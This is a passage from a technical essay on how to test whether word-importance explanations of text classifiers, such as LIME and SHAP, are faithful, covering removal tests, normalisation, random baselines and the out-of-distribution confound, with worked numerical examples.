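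The zero step has the opposite effect on sufficiency. The ERASER paper says only that the aggregate version of sufficiency is analogous to that of comprehensiveness. Taken literally, the zero step then keeps no tokens, so it contributes the full fall in predicted probability from the original text to an empty one. Comparing sufficiency scores from two papers therefore requires checking the code.

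Sufficiency also has two definitions. ERASER keeps the top-ranked tokens, while Edin and colleagues remove tokens one at a time from the bottom of the ranking and average the falls. Keeping the top two words of ten produces the same text as removing the bottom eight, but the two definitions average different sets of these texts. ERASER's bins never keep more than half of the tokens, whereas Edin and colleagues cover every length. In the three-word text, removing the lowest-ranked words first gives falls of 0, 0.05 and 0.45, which average 0.17.

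Another pair of measures comes from *RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers. Its deletion curve plots the classifier's output as pixels are removed, most important first. Its insertion curve starts from an emptied image and plots the output as pixels are restored in the same order. The score is the area under each curve, and a good explanation has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. Over the same steps, the average output during deletion equals the original output minus the AOPC, here 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. The insertion curve uses the same texts as sufficiency.

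*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends deletion over insertion for images, because deletion begins close to the original input, while insertion begins with an arbitrary blank one. The same concern applies to text, where insertion begins with an empty document. The paper also notes that explanations that spread importance widely tend to do better on insertion.

| Measure, in SHAP's order | Better score | Three-word text |
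|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, $k = 1$ | higher | 0.15 |
| Comprehensiveness AOPC, three steps | higher | 0.35 |
| Comprehensiveness AOPC, zero step included | higher | 0.26 |
| Sufficiency, $k = 1$ | lower | 0.05 |
| Sufficiency AOPC, lowest-ranked removed first | lower | 0.17 |
| Deletion, average output over three steps | lower | 0.60 |
| Insertion, average output over three steps | higher | 0.93 |

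All seven numbers describe the same explanation of the same prediction. Software packages add further variants. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for comparing explanations of text classifiers, includes a comprehensiveness measure, for which higher is better, and two curves that also remove or mask the top tokens, for which lower is better. Its comprehensiveness and sufficiency measures are "soft" versions, which perturb tokens partially instead of removing them whole.

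Averages over uneven bins can also differ depending on how they are calculated. Suppose the falls after removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words are 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. Their plain average is 0.204, and ERASER's formula gives 0.17. Measuring the area under straight lines between the points gives an average fall of 0.28 over the range from 0 to 50%, because the wide gap between 20 and 50% gets more weight. The plain average and ERASER's figure mostly reflect the highest-ranked words.

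Some researchers count how many words they must remove before the predicted label changes, and treat a lower count as better. This is easy to explain to a user, but it ignores everything that happens before the label changes. The count also depends on the label the classifier gives an empty text. If that label is "negative", some negative reviews may never change label, whatever the order of removal. In the three-word text, the probability falls to exactly 0.50 and no further.

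### Testing the numbers as well as the order

Every measure so far uses only the ranking of the words. All the methods compared earlier on the three-word text rank "dull" first, "lifeless" second and "film" last, so they all have an AOPC of 0.35, even though their scores for "dull" range from 0.15 to 0.275. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the AOPC. Ignoring the size of the scores may be fine if users only see a few highlighted words. But if someone reads 0.275 as the amount that "dull" added to the probability, they cannot use a ranking test to check whether that is correct.

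One simple check is to delete each word on its own and correlate the resulting falls in the classifier's output with the explanation's scores. The falls are 0.15, 0.05 and 0, and their correlation with the Shapley values is 0.94. Occlusion uses these falls as its scores, so it gets a perfect correlation by construction. Correlation ignores scale, so this check would not catch scores that are all ten times too large.

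Infidelity does catch this. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the expected squared difference between the change an explanation predicts and the change in the output. For word removal, with $\phi_i$ as the score of word $i$ and $S$ as a randomly chosen set of words to remove, it is

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\left(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i - \bigl(f(x) - f(x \setminus S)\bigr)\right)^2\right]$$

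Lower infidelity is better, and the value depends on how the tester draws $S$. The next table gives the infidelity of two sets of scores for the three-word text, first when $S$ is always a single word and then when all seven non-empty sets of words are equally likely.

| Scores for dull, lifeless, film | Single words | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: 0.275, 0.175, 0 | 0.0104 | 0.0089 |
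| Occlusion: 0.15, 0.05, 0 | 0 | 0.0179 |

Occlusion wins only the first test because each test favours a different method. Yeh and colleagues prove that occlusion minimises infidelity when the test removes single features, and that Shapley values minimise it when the test draws its sets with KernelSHAP's weights. An infidelity score therefore needs a stated distribution of removals, chosen to match how the explanation will be used. If users want to know what would happen without a particular word, single-word removals are the right test.

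Their paper also measures "sensitivity", which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. This is a measure of stability, and an explanation that gives every input the same scores gets a perfect result. It has little to do with sensitivity-n, a test of the numbers that Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced. An explanation satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set of $n$ features, the scores in the set add up exactly to the fall caused by removing them together:

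$$\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \setminus S) \quad \text{for every } S \text{ with } |S| = n$$

Occlusion satisfies this for $n = 1$. Exact Shapley values satisfy it when $n$ is the total number of words, if the test and the explanation treat absent words in the same way. For other values of $n$, sometimes no explanation can satisfy it.

If a classifier returns 1 when a text contains "dull" or "lifeless" and 0 otherwise, no scores for a text with both words can satisfy sensitivity-1 and sensitivity-2 together. Removing either word alone changes nothing, so sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0. Removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0, so sensitivity-2 requires the scores to add up to 1. Shapley values give each word 0.5, which satisfies only sensitivity-2, while occlusion gives each word 0 and satisfies only sensitivity-1.

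An explanation of $n$ words has only $n$ scores to match the falls for $2^n - 1$ sets of removed words. If each score equals the fall from removing that word alone, the scores can match the falls for larger sets only if those falls are sums of the single-word falls, which requires that the words do not interact. Ancona and colleagues prove that the five methods they study (occlusion and four methods based on gradients or backpropagation) satisfy sensitivity-n for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly.

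They therefore measure how close each method comes. For each $n$, they draw 100 random sets, remove each one, and correlate the drops in the network's output with the sets' summed scores. They average this correlation over about a thousand inputs per dataset. On film reviews with a very shallow network, all five methods had nearly perfect correlations for almost every $n$, because each word's effect on the output was almost independent of its context. The test cannot tell good explainers apart on such a classifier. Across all their experiments, occlusion's correlation fell steadily as $n$ grew. The study did not include LIME or SHAP.

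### Redundant words

The classifier that needs only one of two words also causes problems for ranking tests. With $k = 1$, any explanation that ranks "dull" first has a comprehensiveness of 0, as an irrelevant word would. Its sufficiency is also 0, which is perfect because "dull" alone is enough for the prediction. If the classifier needed both words, the result would be the opposite, because removing "dull" would lower the classifier's output by the full 1.0, and so would keeping only "dull".

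Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are more informative together than either is alone. Low comprehensiveness with good sufficiency suggests that the text contains several pieces of evidence, each strong enough alone. High comprehensiveness with poor sufficiency suggests that the top words work only together with others. Low comprehensiveness with poor sufficiency is a stronger reason to doubt the explanation.

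Removing words cumulatively helps with redundancy, since the output should fall once the last of the redundant words is gone, but the delay still lowers the score. Edin and colleagues show this with two invented models, each with four features. The first adds 0.7 if either of the first two features is present and 0.3 if either of the last two is. The second adds the same amounts only if both features in a pair are present. Even with the best removal order, the first model's AOPC is only 0.6, compared with 0.925 for the second. A long review that repeats its complaint in every paragraph resembles the first model, so a low score on it may reflect the review's redundancy more than the quality of the explainer.

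### Saturation and log-odds

Even a word with no substitute can appear unimportant if the classifier is very confident. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and levels off before the input's value. The gradient at the input is zero, although the feature is responsible for the whole rise. Probabilities flatten in a similar way near 0 and 1.

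Suppose a review has log-odds of 4.5 for "negative", and each of three words contributes 1.7. Removing them one by one gives the following.

| Words removed | Log-odds | Probability | Fall in probability at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 0.989 | – |
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.943 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.750 | 0.193 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.354 | 0.396 |

The three words have the same effect on the log-odds, but when the effect is measured in probability, the third appears to matter more than eight times as much as the first. A tester who removes only one word would conclude that the classifier barely used it. An explanation could satisfy sensitivity-n for every set of these words if the scores are in log-odds, because the classifier's log-odds are linear in the three words, but not if they are in probabilities.

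A test of an explanation's numerical values should use the same scale as the explanation. Sarpong and Commey's survey takes the classifier's score before conversion to a probability as the output to explain, whereas LIME normally explains the probability. Comparing word scores on one scale with falls in the classifier's output on the other produces an error unrelated to faithfulness. With more than two labels, the log-odds are also safer than one label's raw score, because that score can fall while the label's probability rises if the other labels' scores fall further.

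Ranking tests can use either log-odds or probabilities. Log-odds are better when most predictions are close to 0 or 1, or when the size of the drop matters and not just whether the predicted label stays the same. Probabilities are better for measuring how much the confidence a user sees would drop, or for comparing results with published ERASER scores.

On the log-odds scale, a few extremely confident predictions can dominate an average, because a fall from 0.9999 to 0.999 is a change of 2.3, the same as a fall from 0.50 to 0.09. The median is therefore worth reporting too. The choice of scale also changes how much each removal counts. In the three-word text, removing "dull" accounts for a third of the total fall in probability but just over half of the total fall in log-odds. If the ranking of two explainers reverses when the scale changes, the test has not shown which is better.

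### How many words to remove

The choice of $k$, the number of words removed, can change which explainer scores higher, even on a three-word text. Suppose one explainer ranks the words "dull", "film", "lifeless", and another ranks them "lifeless", "dull", "film". With one word removed, the first explainer scores 0.15 and the second 0.05. With two removed, the first scores 0.15 and the second 0.45. With all three removed, any two explainers tie because no words are left.

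Ancona and colleagues saw a similar reversal on an image of a handwritten digit. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest had a larger effect at first, but after about 20 removals, following the ranking from Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, had more effect. They take this to mean that occlusion is better at describing features in isolation, while Integrated Gradients is better at capturing groups of features.

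In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) compared six methods, including LIME and Partition SHAP, a faster variant of SHAP, on a small neural language model trained as a classifier on e-SNLI. They measured how far each method's top $k$ tokens overlapped with those of the other methods and with tokens that people had highlighted, and examined how $k$ affected these comparisons. With fixed values of $k$, LIME, Partition SHAP and one gradient method agreed best on most comparisons.

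Kamp and colleagues then let $k$ vary with each explanation, counting a token only if it scored higher than both its neighbours and above the sentence average. The advantage of the three leading methods disappeared, mainly because Integrated Gradients and another gradient method improved. The study did not remove any words, so its results cannot establish which methods are more faithful, but they do show that a comparison can depend on where the tester cuts off the list.

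Earlier researchers had used very different cutoffs for $k$, the number of top-scoring tokens treated as important. Kamp and colleagues list fixed values of 1, 2, 6 and 11, and a rule that counted any token scoring above 0.1. That rule selects fewer tokens in longer sentences because individual scores there tend to be smaller. A follow-up, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), adds that too small a $k$ leaves out important tokens, while too large a $k$ includes unimportant ones and makes methods appear to agree.

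A removal test should remove the same number of words, $k$, for every explainer, because removing more words usually lowers the output more. In the e-SNLI study, $k$ averaged 4.5 tokens for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. A removal test with those values would usually favor Integrated Gradients, even if its ranking were no better.

ERASER's rule of using the average length of human-marked passages meets this condition within a dataset. But Zaman and Belinkov (2022) point out in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods in Natural Language Inference* that many datasets have no such passages, and that scores based on a different $k$ for each dataset cannot be compared across datasets. Averaging over several percentages avoids both problems but hides reversals like the one in the three-word text. It is safest to fix the steps before running the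 test and publish the fall at every step alongside the average. On texts of 20 words or fewer, steps of one, two, three and five words are easier to interpret than percentages.

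## Deciding whether a score is high

SHAP's removal order gives the three-word text an AOPC of 0.35. Removing almost any words tends to lower a classifier's output, so whether 0.35 is good depends on what other removal orders would score. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, removed words from film-review sentences in random order and still got an average comprehensiveness of 0.218. A score can be judged by where it falls between the score for removing random words from the same texts and the highest score that any choice of words could give.

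### Comparing with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, turn the floor into a statistical test. They keep the explanation's top-ranked words, remove the rest, and measure how much of the prediction survives. If $s(x)$ is the output for the full text, $s(r)$ the output for the kept words and $s(\emptyset)$ the output for an empty text, the normalised score retention is

$$\text{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

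A value of 1 means that the kept words produce the same output as the full text, and 0 means that they do no better than an empty one. The test then has three steps:

1. Draw $M$ random sets of words from the same text, each the same size as the explanation's set, and compute the retention of each.
2. Count the random sets that the explanation's set beats. Their share is the win rate.
3. Compute a p-value, the probability of doing this well by chance:

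$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets at least as good}}{M + 1}$$

One example is the text "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a classifier calls positive with a probability of 0.78. An explanation picks "gorgeous" and "seductive". The classifier gives these two words alone a probability of 0.72 and an empty text 0.50, so the retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. The pair beats 46 of 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. If the other four sets do at least as well as the pair, p = (4 + 1) / (50 + 1), or about 0.098. With a different removal operator, the win rate is only 68%.

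The ones added in the formula count the explanation's own set among the candidates. Without them, p would be zero whenever no random set did as well, which a sample of 50 sets cannot justify. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) warns against this mistake and estimates that most published p-values from such tests are too small by about $1/M$.

The formula has another problem on short texts. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if, among other conditions, the random draws all differ from one another and from the original. But five words form only ten pairs, so 50 random draws will include the explanation's own pair about five times. Even if that pair scored higher than the other nine, it would beat only about 45 of the 50 draws, and the four draws it failed to beat in the example could all be copies of it. On a text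 this short it is better to score all ten pairs, which also makes it obvious that p cannot fall below 1/10. A 20-word text has 4,845 ways to keep four words, so repeats are too rare to matter.

Some classifiers give an empty text a higher probability of "negative" than they give a mildly negative review. Retention's denominator is then negative, so better word sets get lower retention, which reverses the win rate. Comparing $s(r)$ directly avoids this.

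### One text and many texts

A p-value of 0.098 is weak evidence about a single text, since roughly one random choice in ten would do as well. An average win rate of 92% over 500 texts would be overwhelming evidence that the explainer beats chance. If an explainer picked words at random, its win rate on each text would be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, and its average over 500 texts would fall between about 47.5% and 52.5% in 95% of experiments. Even an average of 55% would be clear evidence that the explainer beats chance, though not by much. Basu and Chakraborty call 50–55% "near-random" and anything above 60% "faithful", but these cutoffs are conventions.

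Counting the texts with a small p-value is less reliable than averaging win rates. Among 500 texts, about 25 will have p below 0.05 by chance alone. Basu and Chakraborty therefore apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, set to limit the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 10%. The correction needs very small p-values, but with 50 random sets the smallest possible is 1/51. Among 500 texts, it will therefore find either none significant or at least 99. In their test of BERT, a widely used language model, with 100 random sets per text, every explainer's share of significant texts was either 0% or above 11%, which is consistent with this arithmetic. A share of 0% may only mean that the tester drew too few random sets.

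An average win rate also needs a confidence interval, which is easy to get with the bootstrap. This involves drawing 500 texts from the original 500 with replacement, averaging their win rates, and repeating the process many times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages. Basu and Chakraborty use 200 repeats, and one of their intervals runs from 92.1% to 97.7% around an average of 94.9%. With 200 repeats, only about five averages lie beyond each end of the interval. I would use at least 1,000, since the extra repeats need no further calls to the classifier. To compare two explainers, I would bootstrap the difference between their scores on each text, because every explainer scores high on some texts.

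Explanations sometimes fall below this floor in practice. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four English datasets with two kinds of explanation, one based on gradients and one on attention (the weights a model uses to combine tokens). When they deleted the unselected words, the explanation had a win rate below 50% against random sets in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation type. Gradient explanations accounted for 14 of the 18. On some short film-review sentences, the gradient explanation selected the word "a" and scored worse than every random set.

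Six of the 18 have win rates between 47.4% and 49.6%, which is too close to chance to call them worse than random. Because a tie counts as a loss, chance itself is slightly below 50% on very short texts. The other twelve are harder to attribute to chance. None of these tests used SHAP or LIME, so the figure of 18 in 56 doesn't show how often those two fail.

Raw scores can hide such failures. In a related experiment, Basu and Chakraborty removed whole steps from language models' written reasoning. One model had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.86 on a sentiment task but a win rate of only 20%, because removing random steps did more damage.

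### Keeping the same amount of text

"Soft" removal tests can break the rule of equal word counts without anyone noticing. They use each word's score as the probability of keeping the word (for sufficiency) or removing it (for comprehensiveness), so they keep or remove more words for an explainer whose scores are higher on average.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) measured the effect in decoder models, which generate text one token at a time and can classify a review by generating the label. On IMDB film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while four gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21. Random scores also got a better soft sufficiency, 0.132 against at most 0.089, because the model had more of the review to work with.

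Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of words and $s_i$ is the score of word $i$, between 0 and 1. Suppose one explainer gives four words the scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them the squares, 0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04. The ranking is the same, but the test keeps 2 words on average with the first set of scores and 1.26 with the second. With a target of 0.315, the correction squares the first set and leaves the second unchanged, so the two explainers tie. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

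After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency with both language models Huang and Chan tested. Some established methods still averaged below random scores on comprehensiveness with each model. Most of the methods beat random scores only when the target was above one half, and Huang and Chan cannot tell whether this is because the models need context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

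They did not test LIME or SHAP. Both produce negative scores, which cannot serve as probabilities, so a tester must first rescale the scores to between 0 and 1. The choice of rescaling also affects how many words remain, which is another reason to fix the target.

### The best possible score

Random baselines do not make scores from different classifiers comparable. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models of four features, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0):

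$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2 = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

With all four features present, both models output 1. Both are linear, so their coefficients are a perfectly faithful explanation. Removing the features of $f_1$ one at a time, from the largest coefficient to the smallest, lowers its output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For $f_2$ the totals are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. The second model scores higher only because it relies mostly on one feature. Random orders average 0.625 for both models, so subtracting this floor would not remove the difference.

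Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any removal order could get on the same text and classifier, and to rescale the score between these limits:

$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}$$

This is the version in the paper's algorithm. Another equation in the paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which must be a misprint because no score could then be above zero. Both linear models get a normalised score of 1 when their features are removed in the right order.

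The three-word text is short enough to try every order.

| Removal order | AOPC | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| dull, lifeless, film | 0.350 | 1.00 |
| lifeless, dull, film | 0.317 | 0.82 |
| dull, film, lifeless | 0.250 | 0.45 |
| film, dull, lifeless | 0.200 | 0.18 |
| lifeless, film, dull | 0.183 | 0.09 |
| film, lifeless, dull | 0.167 | 0.00 |

SHAP's order is the best of the six, so its 0.35 is the highest possible score on this text. The average over all six orders is 0.244, or 0.42 after normalising. A normalised score of 0.4 is therefore slightly worse than chance here, since zero on this scale is the score of the worst order, not a random one. Reporting the random baseline on the same scale helps readers avoid mistaking such a score for a good one.

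The limits are harder to find for longer texts. Edin and colleagues' exact search tries all $N!$ orders in which $N$ words can be removed, which is 479 million orders for 12 words. Many orders pass through the same shortened texts, so an implementation that stores the outputs needs at most $2^{12}$, or 4,096, classifier calls, but that number still doubles with every extra word. For anything longer, they use beam search. It tries every word as the first removal and keeps the best $B$, then extends each of those by every remaining word and again keeps the best $B$, repeating until no words are left. One run looks for the upper limit and another for the lower.

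Beam search takes on the order of $BN^2$ classifier calls, compared with $N$ for an ordinary AOPC. With a beam width of $B = 5$, a text of 100 tokens took about a minute on a data-centre GPU and one of 512 tokens took about ten. That width was enough on most of their datasets, but AG News, which contains short news items, needed 1,000. They suspect that some words there matter only when several are removed together, which a narrow search can miss. They advise doubling $B$ until the limits stop changing. A normalised score above 1 means the beam was too narrow.

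The limits differ greatly between classifiers. On Yelp reviews of at most 12 words, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so an AOPC of 0.25 is close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. To see how much this matters, Edin and colleagues ranked the classifiers before and after normalising, and did the same for the explanation methods. The table gives the Kendall correlation between each pair of rankings, where 1 means the order did not change.

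| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, classifiers | Comprehensiveness, methods | Sufficiency, classifiers | Sufficiency, methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalising changes the ranking of classifiers more than the ranking of explanation methods, except for sufficiency scores on SNLI. SNLI and AG News have only three classifiers each, so swapping two in the ranking changes the correlation a lot. Edin and colleagues conclude that normalising is necessary for comparing classifiers, even two that differ only in their random seed, and for judging whether a single score is high. It is usually unnecessary for ranking LIME against SHAP on one classifier. They found eleven studies in leading venues that compared unnormalised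 scores across models, and those comparisons now look doubtful.

### Is a removal test just another explanation?

Searching for the highest possible faithfulness score also produces an explanation. The word that the best order removes first gets the highest importance score, the second word gets the next highest, and so on. If the search succeeds, this explanation beats LIME and SHAP by construction. Zhou and Shah did this with a beam search that maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. They used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to classify film-review sentences averaging 19 words.

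| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |

LIME's comprehensiveness score is 89% of the way from the random score to the search's score, and SHAP's is 75%. The search took no longer than LIME, and with a beam size of one, it scored better than LIME in less than a tenth of the time. If these two measures define a good explanation, it is hard to see a reason to use LIME.

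Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, reach the harsher conclusion that researchers should not use removal tests to rank explanation methods. They argue that a removal test is itself an attribution method. With a single deleted word, for example, comprehensiveness is just that word's occlusion score. The test therefore measures how closely one explanation method resembles another that nobody has shown to be faithful. They also compared three methods on a BERT sentiment classifier and could make any of them rank first by changing how the test altered the text. The method that ranked last in four versions of the test ranked first in a version they designed around it.

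Zhou and Shah accept that the test and the explanation are interchangeable, and ask whether optimising for the test does any harm. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. A search might give a word a high rank only because removing it happens to confuse the classifier in one fragment. They used random noise to shuffle the rankings, expecting the scores to drop sharply if the search had relied on such quirks. The search's scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods on some measures, but remained the best even with many words out of order.

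The search also did well on a measure it had not optimised. On average, changing the label required removing 25% of the words with the search, compared with 28% with LIME and 36% with SHAP. This measure also relies on removing words, so it shares the premise that Ju and colleagues question, which weakens the evidence.

A better reply is to use information that the explainer cannot see. Zhou and Shah point out that nobody can search for the most accurate prediction in this way, because the correct labels are hidden from the classifier. A removal test hides nothing, since the explainer can query the same classifier on the same fragments. Planting a known reason in the training data gives the test a hidden answer, and on classifiers trained this way the search did about as well as the established methods. Zhou and Shah would also judge explanations by whether they help people do a task measurably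 better, but Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the random highlights showed that this tests usefulness, not faithfulness.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) first trains the classifier to handle masked words, so that the removal measure is more trustworthy, and then uses beam search to look for the explanation that scores best on that measure. Beam search is approximate, and occlusion occasionally found a better-scoring explanation.

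A developer who wants to advertise a classifier as "explainable" can exploit the test too. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test texts. This was possible because the fragments in a removal test look different from ordinary texts.

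I think the circularity objection is right when two methods have similar scores. LIME fits its scores to copies of the text with words deleted, so a high score on a deletion test partly confirms that its regression worked. A gap of 0.06 between LIME and a search that optimised the measure is therefore little evidence of which is more faithful. The objection applies much less to a comparison with random words. If deleting an explanation's top words changes the output no more than deleting random ones, the explanation has failed to identify the words whose deletion matters, however one defines faithfulness.

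## Why unfamiliar texts confound the test

Deleting "dull" from the three-word text lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.80. Part of this fall may be due to the strangeness of the remaining text rather than the loss of "dull" as evidence. The classifier learned from complete reviews, so a text with words missing is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the training data. Training never corrected the classifier's response to such texts.

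Suppose every review in a training set contains "the", and the classifier happens to return 0.50 for any text without it. The word never makes a difference among real reviews, because they all contain it. Yet deleting every "the" from a negative review lowers the predicted probability that it is negative from 0.95 to 0.50, far more than deleting "dull" does.

LIME and SHAP would not reveal this, because they also query the classifier on texts with words missing. Both would give "the" a high score, and the removal test would show a large fall, so the explanation would pass. If the high score is an error, the test repeats that error. Sarpong and Commey think it is an error, and call a model's behaviour on such inputs "extrapolation, not interpretation". Other researchers disagree about what exactly is wrong, and some doubt that there is a problem.

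### Can anyone separate the two causes?

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that without retraining the model on altered inputs, a tester cannot tell whether accuracy drops because information was lost or because the input is unfamiliar. Their evidence comes from images. A standard classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reached 76.68% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%.

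The remaining tenth of the pixels was therefore enough to classify most of the images. Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 points that the original classifier lost. Unfamiliarity may not have caused all 63, because the retrained classifier may have learned to use pixels that the original ignored. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, similarly objects that after retraining, the test no longer measures whether an explanation is correct for the original model.

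Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. They fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy still fell quickly, so this ranking would have scored well on an ordinary removal test. When they retrained the model after removing features, accuracy didn't fall until they started removing the informative ones.

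This example is weaker evidence against ordinary removal tests than it looks. All 16 features share one source of random noise, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative ones to subtract that noise from the other four. In a smaller version, one feature is signal plus noise, a second is the noise alone, and the model computes the first minus the second. The noise feature does not predict the label on its own, but the model relies on it, so a faithful explanation should give it a high score. The ordinary test correctly detects this reliance, while the retrained test measures which features are informative in the data.

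### What people take a score to mean

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that if a trained classifier's output falls when a tester changes the words, the change of words clearly caused the fall. Asking what the classifier would have returned if such altered texts had been familiar means asking about a different classifier, trained on different data.

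Hase and colleagues still think the test is flawed because its scores don't mean what people take them to mean. They call such scores "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). People expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its training data about which words count as evidence. On unfamiliar texts, that data has little influence on the classifier's output. The output depends more on the random seed, which sets the classifier's starting values and the order of its training examples, and on what they call the model prior, the tendencies that come from the designer's choices rather than the data.

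One example is a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, the tester replaces the word with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. Since each text is a single word, every altered text is the same mask token. A word's score is the model's output for that word minus its output for the mask token.

The mask token appeared in BERT's general language training, but it isn't in the sentiment dictionary, so training never determined what sentiment the classifier should give it. The invented numbers below are the probabilities of "negative" from three training runs that differ only in their seed.

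| Run | Output for "dull" | Output for "lifeless" | Output for the mask | Score of "dull" | Score of "lifeless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The three classifiers agree on both words, yet in the explanations "lifeless" is strong evidence for "negative" in run 1 and slight evidence against it in run 3. A removal test can't detect the problem. When the mask token replaces the removed word, comprehensiveness is the same subtraction as the explanation, so the two match perfectly in every run. SHAP has the same weakness, because the Shapley value of the only word in a text is also the classifier's output with the word minus its output without it.

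In this example the seed shifts all the scores equally, so "dull" always ranks above "lifeless". In longer texts each deletion leaves a different fragment, so the seed can also change the order. Two classifiers might both give the three-word text 0.95. If one returns 0.80 without "dull" and 0.90 without "lifeless", and the other returns 0.90 and 0.80, single-word deletion ranks "dull" above "lifeless" for the first classifier and below it for the second.

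*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) measured how much explanations vary with the random seed. The study trained two classifiers for each combination of four pretrained language models and four datasets. The two differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top of the pretrained model, and they agreed on the vast majority of predictions. On texts where they agreed, the study compared the quarter of tokens that KernelSHAP ranked highest for each classifier.

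The average overlap was 65%, measured as the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of equal size with this overlap share about four-fifths of their tokens. Unfamiliar texts are only one possible reason for the differences. KernelSHAP's random sampling adds some variation, and when a review contains several words of praise, two classifiers may actually rely on different ones.

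Zafar and colleagues also explained classifiers whose top layers had random, untrained weights. They replaced tokens in the order of their scores until the predicted label changed. On film-review sentences with BERT, KernelSHAP's order changed the label after about half as many replacements as a random order. They count this as a failed test, because an explanation of an untrained classifier shouldn't look good.

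That conclusion seems too harsh on KernelSHAP. A faithful explainer should find the words that move the output of any classifier, including a meaningless one. But the result does support Hase and colleagues, because an explanation can score better than random words even when the classifier has learned nothing about the task. A good score therefore doesn't show that the top words reflect what the classifier learned.

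### Is behaviour on odd texts a fact about the classifier?

Someone responsible for a deployed classifier might reply that this doesn't disqualify the test, because the classifier's response to any text, ordinary or odd, is a fact about how it behaves. Its owner should know, for example, if its score falls to 0.50 whenever "the" is missing.

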